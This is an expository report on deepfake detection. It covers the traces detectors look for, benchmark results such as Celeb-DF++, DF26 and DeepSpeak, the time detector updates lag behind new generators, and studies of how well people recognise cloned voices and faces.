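A face swap leaves a *blending edge* where the new face meets the old footage. Even after the software softens this edge, the two sides may differ slightly in colour, sharpness or noise. Developers can teach a detector to find such edges without deepfakes. They make two slightly different copies of a genuine photograph, blend the face from one copy into the other, and label the result as fake. A detector trained this way can't depend on the peculiarities of one generator. But it is less useful against talking-head models. Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) explain in *TalkingHeadBench* that these models generate the whole moving face and so avoid the blending edge.

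*Frequency patterns* are a second kind of trace. Many generators build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers in several steps, which can leave a faint, regular texture. People rarely notice it, but it stands out when a program separates fine detail from coarse detail. Compression discards much of the fine detail, including some of these traces.

Other detectors look for inconsistencies over time, such as flicker, odd head movements, unnatural blinking or lips that don't match the sound. Some check for the tiny changes in skin colour that a heartbeat causes. These checks can stop working as generators improve. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, note that newer models have largely overcome the blinking problem.

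Many detectors learn to recognise fake videos entirely from labelled examples, so they can use any difference between the genuine and fake videos, including accidental ones.

### Frame-based and temporal designs

A frame-based detector scores single images, typically 32 frames spread evenly through the video, and averages the scores. It can detect blending edges and frequency patterns but not flicker. A temporal detector processes frames in sequence. TALL tiles successive frames into one large image so an ordinary image network can compare them. AltFreezing alternates between training the parts of the network that handle space and the parts that handle time, so the network can't rely on only one of them. PwTF-DVD measures how fast each pixel changes over time.

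Richings and colleagues tested how much the order of frames helps detection, using DeepSpeak, a collection of genuine and fake webcam videos. In their detector, an image network extracted features from each face and a recurrent network processed those features in order. The detector sorted videos into genuine recordings, face swaps, lip-sync fakes and avatars. The image network alone was right 91.1% of the time, and adding the recurrent network raised this to 94.1%. When the recurrent network instead received features from a model trained only to recognise people, accuracy was 65.0%. Most of the evidence of fakery was therefore in single frames.

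Large pre-trained vision models such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images, now serve as a base for face deepfake detectors, as speech foundation models do for voice detectors. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes GenD, which changes only the 0.03% of the vision model's parameters that rescale values between layers. Changing so few parameters preserves most of what the model learned about ordinary images, even when the training data contains few kinds of fakes. Two other recent detectors, Effort and ForensicsAdapter, also adapt CLIP.

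### From FaceForensics++ to Celeb-DF++

Many of these detectors train on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of 1,000 genuine YouTube videos and 4,000 fakes made with four methods. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) lists the methods as DeepFakes, Face2Face, FaceSwap and NeuralTextures. Two swap faces, and the other two change the expression or mouth of the person already in the video.

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020 was much larger, with 23,654 genuine clips of paid actors and 104,500 fakes from eight methods. It also provided early evidence that detectors do worse on unfamiliar material. The leading entry on the public test was about 83% accurate. On a hidden test that included videos from the internet, the ranking changed, and the winner was only about 65% accurate.

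Later collections added more generators. DF40 (2024) covers 40 methods in four categories: face swapping, face reenactment (making a face copy someone else's movements), whole-face synthesis and facial editing. According to *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026), DF40 reserves some generators for testing, including the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab and the commercial avatar service HeyGen.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made the 53,196 fake videos in *Celeb-DF++* from 590 YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities. They used 22 methods, including eight for face swapping, seven for reenactment and seven for talking faces. Most of the talking-face fakes are strictly one-image clones, because the generator received only the first frame of a video and a recording of speech.

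On the original Celeb-DF, which has a single face-swapping method, 24 detectors trained mostly on FaceForensics++ had an average AUC of 80.9%. On the newer Celeb-DF++, the average was 73.8%. ForensicsAdapter, the best detector on the original set, fell from 95.7% to 75.1%. Effort did best on Celeb-DF++, with 85.1%.

Li and colleagues then retrained eight detectors on the single face-swapping method in Celeb-DF and tested them on each of the others. These are some of the AUCs:

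| Generator | Type of fake | Effort | Average of eight detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | Face swap | 99.0% | 87.9% |
| SimSwap | Face swap | 92.1% | 65.7% |
| HyperReenact | Reenactment | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| LivePortrait | Reenactment | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| FLOAT | Talking face | 86.8% | 74.9% |
| EchoMimic | Talking face | 54.6% | 46.3% |
| SadTalker | Talking face | 48.8% | 45.7% |

Effort, trained on one face-swapping method, detected all the other face swaps with an AUC of at least 92%. It was much less reliable on faces animated from a single image. SadTalker, which makes such animations, dates from 2023, so newness doesn't explain why its fakes were hard to detect. Effort's single-frame AUC also fell from 83.0% to 79.0% and then 70.1% as Li and colleagues compressed the videos more heavily.

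### DF26

Celeb-DF++ consists of manipulated or animated faces. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) instead tested detectors on videos from models that generate the person, the room and the lighting together. Its 271 genuine clips and 2,420 generated ones each show one person speaking to a camera, at an official event or in a studio. The seven generators came out between July 2025 and March 2026.

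To keep the content of genuine and fake clips similar, the team had Gemini 2.5, a vision-language model, describe four frames of each genuine clip without naming the person, then gave every generator the same description. In a second mode, three open models also received the clip's first frame. Restrictions on the platform the team used limited the four commercial models to text input and prevented them from generating clips of official statements. The team rejected source clips that contained captions, logos or more than one person.

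None of the nine detectors had trained on DF26. All had trained on FaceForensics++:

| Detector | Design | AUC on Celeb-DF++ | AUC on DF26 | EER on DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | Temporal | 94.3% | 49.8% | 49.9% |
| PwTF-DVD | Temporal | 92.3% | 63.1% | 41.0% |
| GenD-PE | Frame-based | 89.9% | 69.7% | 35.9% |
| GenD-CLIP | Frame-based | 85.2% | 54.2% | 47.7% |
| GenD-DINO | Frame-based | 82.6% | 54.7% | 47.3% |
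| DFD-HR | Frame-based | 81.6% | 63.5% | 40.7% |
| FSFM | Frame-based | 79.6% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| Effort | Frame-based | 78.7% | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| ForensicsAdapter | Frame-based | 75.6% | 56.6% | 45.8% |

DFD-FCG performed very well on the 22 generators in Celeb-DF++ but no better than guessing on DF26. Success on many unfamiliar generators is therefore weak evidence that a detector will succeed on a new one that works differently. Even the best detector, GenD-PE, would miss more than a third of fakes and wrongly flag more than a third of real samples at its equal error rate (EER) threshold. Two members of Shykula's team had helped to build GenD-PE.

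The averages hide large differences between generators. The last column below gives the share of fakes that viewers recognised in a separate experiment:

| Generator and input | DFD-FCG (AUC) | PwTF-DVD (AUC) | GenD-PE (AUC) | Recognised by viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0, text | 20.5% | 34.5% | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| Kling 3.0, text | 27.4% | 60.4% | 71.0% | 58.5% |
| Veo 3.1, text | 29.6% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 47.5% |
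| Wan 2.6, text | 60.3% | 71.6% | 88.3% | 75.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, text | 76.5% | 56.7% | 82.7% | 42.7% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, image | 41.1% | 41.9% | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Wan 2.2, text | 58.4% | 92.9% | 58.6% | 52.1% |
| Wan 2.2, image | 61.3% | 87.7% | 66.1% | 33.6% |
| LTX 2.3, text | 45.9% | 64.0% | 71.4% | 45.4% |
| LTX 2.3, image | 61.1% | 79.5% | 81.5% | 25.2% |

An AUC far below 50% means the detector usually scored the fakes as more genuine than the real clips. DFD-FCG did this with three of the four commercial generators. Both temporal detectors scored more than 20 points higher on average on open models than on commercial ones.

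Some of that gap may come from how the files were encoded. Clips from the open models have about a quarter to a third of the bitrate of the genuine clips, while the commercial models' clips have bitrates similar to the genuine ones. A detector that responds to heavy compression would therefore detect the open models' clips more easily. Frame rate may matter too. Wan 2.2 produces 16 frames per second and the other generators produce 24 or 30, and PwTF-DVD, which measures changes over time, had its two best results on Wan 2.2. Shykula and colleagues warn that the comparison between open and commercial models doesn't establish a cause.

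DF26 is also only partly about cloning. Its 1,607 text-to-video clips show people who fit a description rather than copies of a named person. The other 813 start from a frame of a real person, so they are closer to cloning a face from one photograph. The clips last only four to six seconds. Some files contain sound, but the benchmark covers only the picture, so it doesn't show whether detectors could use the voice or its match with the lips. The set is small, but chance doesn't explain the main result. When the team resampled the videos, the AUC of PwTF-DVD stayed between 60.1% and 66.2% in 95% of cases.

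### Retraining on one new generator

Shykula and colleagues next asked whether the detectors failed because the new fakes are inherently hard to detect or because FaceForensics++ is out of date. They took GenD-PE's vision model, without the training on FaceForensics++, and trained it on official-statement clips from a single open generator working from images. They then tested it on the other two kinds of scene. The AUCs were:

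| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Average, all generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 69.9% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 50.6% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 72.3% |

Training the detector on HunyuanVideo raised its AUC to at least 93% on three commercial generators that were absent from its training data. Bitrate can't easily explain this, because HunyuanVideo's clips have a low bitrate and the commercial clips don't. But the team re-encoded the genuine clips from videos that were already compressed, and a detector could learn to treat the marks of repeated compression as a sign that a clip is genuine. That clue would also work on the commercial fakes.

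If the gains are real, most of the failure on Grok Imagine and Veo came from unfamiliar traces rather than a lack of traces. Müller and colleagues found the same for older speech fakes. But the results give no basis on which a developer could have chosen HunyuanVideo in advance. Training on LTX 2.3 gave a lower average than training on the 2019 data, and no choice of training data helped with Kling. The detector trained on HunyuanVideo reached only 83.2% on HunyuanVideo's own image-based clips. Those clips may be hard to detect, or 71 training fakes may have been too few.

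### What viewers recognised

Volunteers in the viewing experiment, mostly students at technical universities, labelled 30 silent five-second clips per session as real or fake. Half the clips were fake, and equal numbers came from DF26, Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak. The team collected 232 sessions from an estimated 118 people.

Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes in DF26, compared with 74.5% in Celeb-DF++ and 69.8% in DeepSpeak. They correctly labelled between 73% and 76% of the genuine clips in each dataset. In DF26, they called only 24.0% of the genuine clips fake, so they were more than twice as likely to suspect a fake clip as a genuine one. Shykula and colleagues describe the result on DF26 fakes as barely above chance, which understates viewers' ability to tell the two apart. Viewers' two error rates on DF26 average 35.7%, almost the same as GenD-PE's EER.

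LTX 2.3 was the exception. When it started from a real first frame, viewers called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, hardly more often than genuine ones, yet three detectors had AUCs between 79.5% and 83.8% on the same clips. By contrast, viewers recognised 76.5% of Grok Imagine's clips as fake, but no detector trained on FaceForensics++ had an AUC above 66.5% on them.

The older fakes show the same reversal. Viewers recognised 94% of LivePortrait's clips and 80% of SadTalker's, although Effort had failed on SadTalker in the test by Li and colleagues. They recognised only 42% of the face swaps from HifiFace and 43% of those from InSwapper, which Effort detected with AUCs of about 97%. Viewers gave only about 40 to 70 answers per generator, so their percentages are rough. Even so, how convincing a clip looks is evidently a poor guide to whether software will detect it.

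### One-photo face swaps and talking heads

TalkingHeadBench is closer than most of DF26 to what an impersonator would do. Xiong and colleagues used six open generators to animate portrait photographs with speech or another person's movements. They discarded about 63% of the results, either because people could see faults or because four existing detectors were all at least 90% confident that a clip was fake. The final set has 2,994 fakes, including clips from two extra generators for testing.

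In the strictest test, they trained seven detectors on five of the generators and tested them on the sixth, with different people. TALL, the best overall, had these results:

| Unfamiliar generator | AUC | Fakes caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AniPortrait, from speech | 100% | 100% |
| AniPortrait, from video | 100% | 100% |
| Hallo | 100% | 99% |
| LivePortrait | 100% | 93% |
| Hallo2 | 97% | 84% |
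| EMOPortraits | 97% | 48% |

An AUC of 97% on EMOPortraits still meant missing half the fakes at a false-alarm rate that many operators would consider too high. TALL caught all 66 clips from MAGI-1, a video generator it had not trained on. The corresponding result for Hallo3 rests on only ten clips.

These figures are much better than those from DF26, partly because the detectors had trained on other recent talking heads. The detectors may also have benefited from differences in background unrelated to synthesis, since the fakes start from Flickr photographs and the genuine videos come from YouTube and a collection of celebrity clips. Heat maps of the parts of the picture that influenced TALL show that some of its errors on EMOPortraits were based on the background rather than the face.

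DeepSpeak avoids this problem because its fakes and genuine videos show the same volunteers in front of their own webcams. For *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded 500 people and made more than 50 hours of fakes. Each face swap used a single frame of someone who already resembled the person in the footage, and each avatar used a single still image. Four published detectors did reasonably well on the data they had been built for but failed on DeepSpeak. Fine-tuning two versions of GenConViT on DeepSpeak raised their F1 scores there above 0.9 but lowered their scores on the original test below 0.2. An operator who updates a detector this way may therefore lose protection against older fakes.

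Richings and colleagues compared two versions of DeepSpeak, from August 2024 and April 2025, which share neither people nor the exact tools behind the fakes. The second version also adds avatars made from one image. Their detector had these results:

| Training version | Test version | AUC | Fakes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 99.7% | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| First | Second | 90.2% | 64.2% | 4.2% |
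| Second | Second | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Second | First | 94.5% | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The newer fakes were no harder to detect once the detector had trained on similar ones. Richings and colleagues suggest that the second version generalises better because its fakes are better and more varied, but the last row only partly supports this. The detector caught nearly all the older fakes but wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the older genuine videos, so genuine webcam footage can also be unfamiliar to a detector.

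Detectors had even more trouble with live avatars. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) contains 200 recorded video calls between volunteers and AI characters from the companies HeyGen and Tavus. The characters had stock faces, not clones of chosen people. One version of GenConViT had an EER of 33% on HeyGen's avatars, the best result the paper reports for a video detector, but 72% on Tavus's. Four out of five volunteers said afterwards that they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI. The question revealed that it had been one, so some may have overestimated how quickly they noticed.

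## How quickly detectors catch up with new generators

In several of the tests above, retraining restored much of the accuracy that detectors had lost on new generators. Anyone who relies on a detector also needs to know how long an update takes, because fakes from a new generator may go unnoticed until the detector is updated.

### The update cycle

An update has five steps, and each can add delay:

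1. *A new generator appears.* Developers announce most public models, but nobody announces a model that a criminal group has adapted for its own use.
2. *The defender collects samples.* This is easy with a downloadable model. A commercial service may charge for each clip or refuse some requests, as the DF26 team found.
3. *The defender retrains the detector.* The training data should include older fakes and genuine recordings as well as the new fakes, with compressed and noisy copies of all three.
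4. *The defender rechecks older fakes and genuine recordings*, then sets the threshold again. If the new version misses fakes that the old one caught, the defender goes back to step 3.
5. *Customers install the new version.* A bank may want to try it on its own calls first.

### A worked example of the lag

Suppose a generator that fools current detectors comes out every two months, and detector updates are installed six weeks after each release. Two months is about 8.7 weeks, so a detector would be vulnerable to the newest generator about 69% of the time.

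Write *T* for the time between generators and *L* for the time an update takes. The share of time with a gap is *L*/*T* as long as *L* is shorter than *T*. If updates take longer than that, there is always a gap. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Time with a gap |
|---|---|
| New generator every eight weeks, six-week update | 75% |
| Update takes two weeks | 25% |
| New generator every four weeks | 100% |
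| Detector already catches every second new generator | 38% |
| Generators appear at random, eight weeks apart on average | 53% |

The last figure is 1 − e^(−6/8). It is lower than 75% because random releases sometimes fall close together, so their gaps overlap and the detector misses two or more generators at the same time.

The share of time with a gap differs from the share of fakes missed. If there is a gap 75% of the time, the newest generator might produce a tenth of all fakes during those periods. A detector that misses all of those would miss 7.5% of fakes overall because of the gap. But an impersonator who picks the newest generator will get past the detector whenever there is a gap. If a generator stays private and defenders never obtain labelled samples of its output, the gap may never close.

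A two-month interval may be too long for video, because the seven generators in DF26 came out within nine months. However, some detectors worked on some of these generators.

### A continuously updated detector

In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) studied a real update cycle for an image and video detector. Both work for BitMind, which sells the detector, and they took the results for competing detectors from other papers.

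BitMind gets its training data and much of its detector's design from an open competition on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Some participants supply fakes from current generators and earn more when those fakes fool existing detectors. Others submit detectors, and the best one in each round takes the whole reward. BitMind extends and fine-tunes the winning design, then gives customers a fixed version. The competition refreshes its test material about every four hours, so fakes from a new generator can enter it within hours.

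Miyachi and Uys ran three versions of each model on the same test set. Its fakes came from generators that were absent from the first version's training data, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6 for video. The AUCs were:

| Media | 7 November 2025 | January 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 84.2% | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| Video | 86.4% | 90.4% | 93.6% |

The November figures show how the detector handled unfamiliar generators. The later versions had trained on other output from the same families of generators, so their figures show how much performance an update recovers. On images, most of the gain came with the first update, and the second added only 1.1 points. The April version still ranked a genuine image as more suspicious than a fake in about one pair out of ten, so training on a generator's output does not guarantee reliable detection. The versions may differ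 in design, so fresh data may explain only part of the gain.

Successive versions in this test are between 65 and 94 days apart. For a generator released at a random moment in that period, the next version would have come about 40 days later on average, assuming BitMind issued no others in between and each version covered everything released before it. That is close to the six weeks in the example above. New fakes can enter the competition within hours, so most of the delay comes after the first samples arrive.

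In a second test, the April version processed fakes that the competition had produced in late June and early July. It caught 92.3% of 16,068 images and 80.0% of 17,039 videos, and the rates changed little over the three weeks. Although these fakes are newer than the detector, many may come from generators it was trained on. The test set contained no genuine media, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate.

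The competition rewards calibration as well as accuracy, but the detector did not stay well calibrated on every kind of image. On a set of face swaps that included compressed, shrunken and digitally enhanced copies, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points.

### Benchmarks in order of release

A benchmark can imitate the passage of time by training a detector on generators released before a cut-off date and testing it on those released later. Miyachi and Uys describe AI-GenBench, a 2025 benchmark of 36 image generators that repeats this process with successively later cut-off dates. Developers can then see how far accuracy falls at each step and how much of the loss retraining recovers.

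Miyachi and Uys used the benchmark's images without this time order. Their detector had an AUC of 99.5%, but at its fixed threshold it caught only 86.3% of the fakes, and between 41% and 53% of those from four generators used mainly to fill in part of an image. Because the test ignored release dates, the high AUC is no evidence that the detector keeps up with new generators.

The two versions of the DeepSpeak face-video dataset, released eight months apart, allow a small test over time. The detector built by Richings and colleagues missed far more of the fakes in the newer version. But release dates are only a rough guide to how unfamiliar a fake will be, because an old program can still produce unfamiliar fakes, as MaryTTS did in ASVspoof 5.

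### Adapting with few samples

Collecting a large training set for every new generator takes time, so researchers have tried to adapt detectors with less data. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024), the paper behind the Sonar collection, explored fine-tuning speech detectors on a few labelled examples. The benefit of a small sample can vary widely between generators. In DF26's retraining test, 71 fakes from one video generator improved detection of Grok Imagine videos but not Kling videos.

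Labels are often harder to get than recordings. A social media platform receives plenty of audio but doesn't know which clips are fake. Thani, Singh and Singh (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations*, tried to adapt a detector using labelled speech from one collection and unlabelled speech from another. Their method works as follows:

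1. The foundation model wav2vec 2.0 turns each clip into 1,024 numbers.
2. The method keeps the 512 numbers that best separate genuine from fake speech in the labelled collection, then compresses them to 256.
3. It transforms the labelled data so that the correlations between these numbers match those in the unlabelled collection.
4. A simple classifier trains on the transformed data.

Adapting a detector from labelled speech in ASVspoof 2019 to unlabelled speech in another collection, Fake-or-Real, raised accuracy from 52.0% to 62.7%. The same method was about 95% accurate when trained and tested on a single collection. The gain may be small partly because about 90% of ASVspoof 2019 is fake, compared with about 50% of Fake-or-Real. Adaptation matches the overall statistics of the two collections, so it makes a mostly fake collection resemble a half-fake one, which can blur the difference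 between real and fake speech that the classifier needs.

Retraining on a large labelled collection works much better. *AUDETER* (2025) describes a collection of synthetic speech that cut the error rates of existing detectors by 44% to 52% when they were trained on it. The error on In-the-Wild fell to 4.17%. Fine-tuning on labelled fakes from social media also helps, at least on other fakes from the same source.

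### Forgetting older fakes

An update can make a detector worse at recognising older fakes. Training on new fakes changes parameters that the detector also uses to recognise old ones, and if the training data contains no old fakes, nothing in the training penalises mistakes on them. This is probably why two versions of GenConViT did badly on their original test after Barrington and colleagues fine-tuned them on DeepSpeak. The decline matters because impersonators can keep using old generators.

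The simplest remedy is to keep old fakes in the training data, which makes each update slower and more expensive. A developer could instead train a separate detector for each generator and flag a recording if any detector does, but the false alarms would add up. If ten detectors each flag 1% of genuine recordings and their errors are independent, together they would flag 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

BitMind's image model, trained mostly on recent fakes, has a related weakness with older ones. Its AUC was 95.0% on single frames from DF40, but lower on two older collections, at 81.1% on FaceForensics++ and 67.4% on Facebook's 2020 challenge. The model had not been built for either older collection, so the lower scores may reflect a gap in coverage rather than forgetting. BitMind's separate model for face video had an AUC of 94.7% on the 2020 challenge.

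### The Podonos leaderboard

Podonos, a company that evaluates synthetic voices, published five rounds of a leaderboard for deepfake speech detectors between May and October 2026. According to its announcement of the first round, *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, Podonos created the leaderboard because nearly all companies that sell detectors advertise about 99% accuracy, but each measures it on recordings it chose itself.

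Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) give the fullest account of the leaderboard in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Their employer, Neural Defend, led the October round. The test has 4,524 English clips averaging 4.8 seconds, half genuine and half synthetic. The fakes come from about 25 generators, including ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox. Podonos keeps the full list of generators and the labels secret.

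Podonos treats 95% accuracy as the standard for a detector that is ready for commercial use:

| Round | Systems | At least 95% accurate | Leader and its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 8 | 2 | Resemble AI, 98.05% |
| 23 June | 16 | 4 | Resemble AI, 98.05% |
| 14 August | 18 | 6 | Resemble AI, 99.47% |
| 27 September | 23 | 8 | deetech.ai, 99.56% |
| 29 October | 28 | 13 | Neural Defend, 99.93% |

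The test stayed the same throughout, so these figures don't show that detectors were catching up with new generators month by month. Podonos' June report, *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, confirms that the clips, labels and scoring had not changed since May. The October round has the same number of clips, and most of the June systems still have exactly the same scores.

Nearly all the growth came from new entries. The four systems that met the standard in June still met it in October, along with nine newcomers. None of the systems that fell short in June met it later. There are signs of real improvement in Resemble AI's second model, which made 24 errors compared with 88 for its first, and in Aurigin AI's accuracy, which rose from 96.75% to 98.21%.

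Most companies run their own detectors on the clips and send Podonos the answers. Under the October rules, a company can submit once a month and sees its result before deciding whether to publish it, so weak results may never appear. The genuine speech comes from VCTK and two other public collections, so many detectors have probably trained on similar speech, as in RVCBench. Resemble AI led the first three rounds. It also makes Chatterbox, one of the generators in the test, and has used Podonos to evaluate it.

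A detector can meet the standard and still raise many false alarms. Pindrop, which scored 95.05%, flagged 6.2% of the genuine clips as fake. Podonos has prepared telephone-compressed versions of the clips but had not published results for them by the end of October.

In June, none of the nine open-source detectors scored above 63%, including two that had trained on ASVspoof 5. An open model first met the standard in August. The June result seems to have depended heavily on which open models Podonos chose, since a simple wav2vec 2.0 detector was 90.6% accurate on DFBench (2025), an earlier leaderboard with the same number of clips in the same six file formats. The two tests may use the same clips, though neither organisation has confirmed it. If they do, all the generators date from 2025 or earlier, and the detectors that led in October 2026 had about a year to catch up with them.

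### ImageCLEF 2026

ImageCLEF 2026, a research competition, had one task for making fakes and another for detecting them. Its *Call for Participation* invited teams to produce images and speech that matched a given identity and could fool detectors. Teams made their fakes between 3 March and 3 April. The detection task followed from 7 April to 7 May, so detection teams had the unlabelled test files for a month.

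Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, describe a team that entered both speech tasks. For the first, each team cloned 16 speakers, with 30 sentences per speaker. The score was:

quality × (0.7 × share of other teams' checks passed + 0.3 × share of organisers' checks passed)

The team's clones came first with a score of 0.430. Its detector scored 0.952 in the second task and caught every fake made by the participating teams. Kim and colleagues see this difference as a structural advantage for detection, because a clone has to get past every model in a detector that combines several.

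However, the two scores are on different scales. Even clones that fooled every detector would have scored only 0.719 with the same audio quality. The winning clones succeeded more often than they failed, passing 61% of the checks by other teams' detectors and 56% of those by the organisers' detectors. The argument about combined models also doesn't quite fit the team's own detector, which took a weighted average of four models' scores, so three models that miss a trace can outweigh one that detects it.

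The detector also benefited from features of the test. All the genuine reference recordings had a sampling rate of 16,000 samples per second, so the team labelled every file with a different rate as fake. That rule classified 1,440 of the 11,520 files without any analysis of the speech. The team then ranked the files by score and labelled only the 960 least suspicious as genuine, based on its estimate of how many fakes the test contained. A bank can't count on impersonators using a different sampling rate, and it doesn't know in advance how many of its callers are fake. Even with these aids, the detector flagged 11.25% of the genuine speech as fake in a set the organisers had held back.

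Detection was harder in the image tasks. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes an entry under the same team name that scored 0.417 for making fakes and 0.699 for detecting them. Its detector was 99.4% accurate on the organisers' fakes but 88.2% on those made by participating teams. The paper attributes the drop mainly to differences in how the two groups made their fakes.

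## How well people recognise cloned voices and faces

Until developers update a detector to recognise a new generator's output, the person who hears or sees that output is often the only check. In some experiments, people judge whether a voice sounds human, in others whether it sounds like a particular person, and in a few whether a clip is a genuine recording of that person. The answers can differ for the same voice. For example, a navigation app's voice may sound human without sounding like anyone the listener knows, and an impressionist may sound like a politician in a clip that isn't a recording of the politician.

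### Whether a clone sounds like the person

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people from the DeepSpeak collection, using ElevenLabs' instant service and only each speaker's first two answers. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who said whether the same person was speaking in both. The instructions did not mention AI.

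Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked 1,290 listeners the same question about 100 public figures, using interviews, podcasts and clones from another commercial service, Cartesia. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person":

| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues, median listener | Tang and Groh, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
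| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners did worse even on real voices, probably because the two recordings came from different occasions. When both clips came from a single recording, 91% of answers were "same". DeepSpeak's volunteers recorded all their answers through one web application, probably with the same microphone. Tang and Groh's listeners were also mostly comparing strangers' voices, since they didn't correctly name the public figure in 78% of trials. Clones scored only ten points below a second genuine recording, so a voice that seems slightly wrong is weak evidence of a fake.

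### Whether a clone sounds human

Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 listeners and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. So a clone that passes as the right person when listeners aren't thinking about AI can still arouse suspicion when they are.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. They cloned 40 speakers with the same ElevenLabs service, using about four minutes of speech each. Fifty British listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings to be human. In a later experiment with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The team had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the real and cloned clips, which may explain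 part of the difference from Barrington's result.

Whether listeners judge a voice to be human also depends on the other clips in the test. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to a separate group of listeners, mixed with voices that ElevenLabs had invented rather than cloned. This group judged 81% of the human recordings to be human, compared with 62% when the other voices were clones.

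Two other experiments allow a comparison between older and newer fakes. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people on English and Mandarin clips, with fakes from an older type of generator. People who heard one clip at a time recognised 73.0% of the fakes and 67.8% of the real clips. Those who heard real and fake versions of the same sentence picked out the fake 85.6% of the time, but someone answering a phone has no second version for comparison. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 online game with newer fakes from 138 systems and collected 35,532 answers from 1,768 players.

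### How a habit of answering changes accuracy

People who tend to answer "fake" catch more fakes than equally skilled people who tend to answer "real". Signal detection theory separates this tendency from skill. It assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of how artificial it sounds, and that the listener answers "fake" when the impression passes a cut-off. It also assumes that the impressions follow one bell curve for real clips and another for fakes. Skill, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations.

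Take a listener with a *d*′ of 1. The cut-off may lie midway between the two averages, or half a standard deviation to either side:

| Habit | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | Correct overall, half fake | Correct overall, one in ten fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "fake" | 84% | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| No leaning | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Leans towards "real" | 50% | 84% | 67% | 81% |

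The listener hears equally well in every row. To calculate *d*′ from published results, convert the two shares in the middle columns to standard deviations on the normal curve and add them. In the first row, 84% becomes 1 and 50% becomes 0. The same calculation gives these approximate values for the voice experiments:

| Experiment | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
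| Online game, 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.2 |
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 73.0% | 67.8% | 1.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.9 |

Players were more suspicious of real speech than in 2021, and also worse at telling it from fakes. Müller and Choong agree about the suspicion but conclude that people hear the flaws in fakes as well as they did in 2021. If skill had stayed the same, however, that much extra suspicion would have raised the share of fakes recognised to about 80%. Instead, the share fell slightly.

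The game also does not establish that the public trusts recordings less. Its genuine clips had changed too, and now included online recordings of public figures. Better fakes may have made players doubt real clips during the game itself, as happened with Lavan's listeners.

Players recognised 75.4% of fakes from older encoder-decoder systems but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which is close to Barrington's result for ElevenLabs. A detector running alongside the game was right 94.5% of the time, although its training data may have included many of the same generators.

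### Whether knowing the speaker helps

People who know a speaker can also judge whether the words are plausible. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested 2,215 people on real and fabricated political speeches. Barrington and colleagues put accuracy in that study at 80% or more, and note that most listeners know such speakers well. Fakes with synthetic voices were harder to recognise than the same fakes voiced by actors. Changing the proportion of fakes had no statistically significant effect on how well people told real speeches from fabricated ones.

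But knowing a speaker can mislead listeners. Hope McVean of Lancaster University describes a preliminary study of 120 people in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Listeners correctly identified 63% of AI-generated clips of Donald Trump, compared with about 73% for Linus Sebastian, a less famous online presenter. One listener decided that a clip must be genuine because the speaker was an "idiot". The study used only two speakers, so the difference may come from the quality of the clones rather than from fame.

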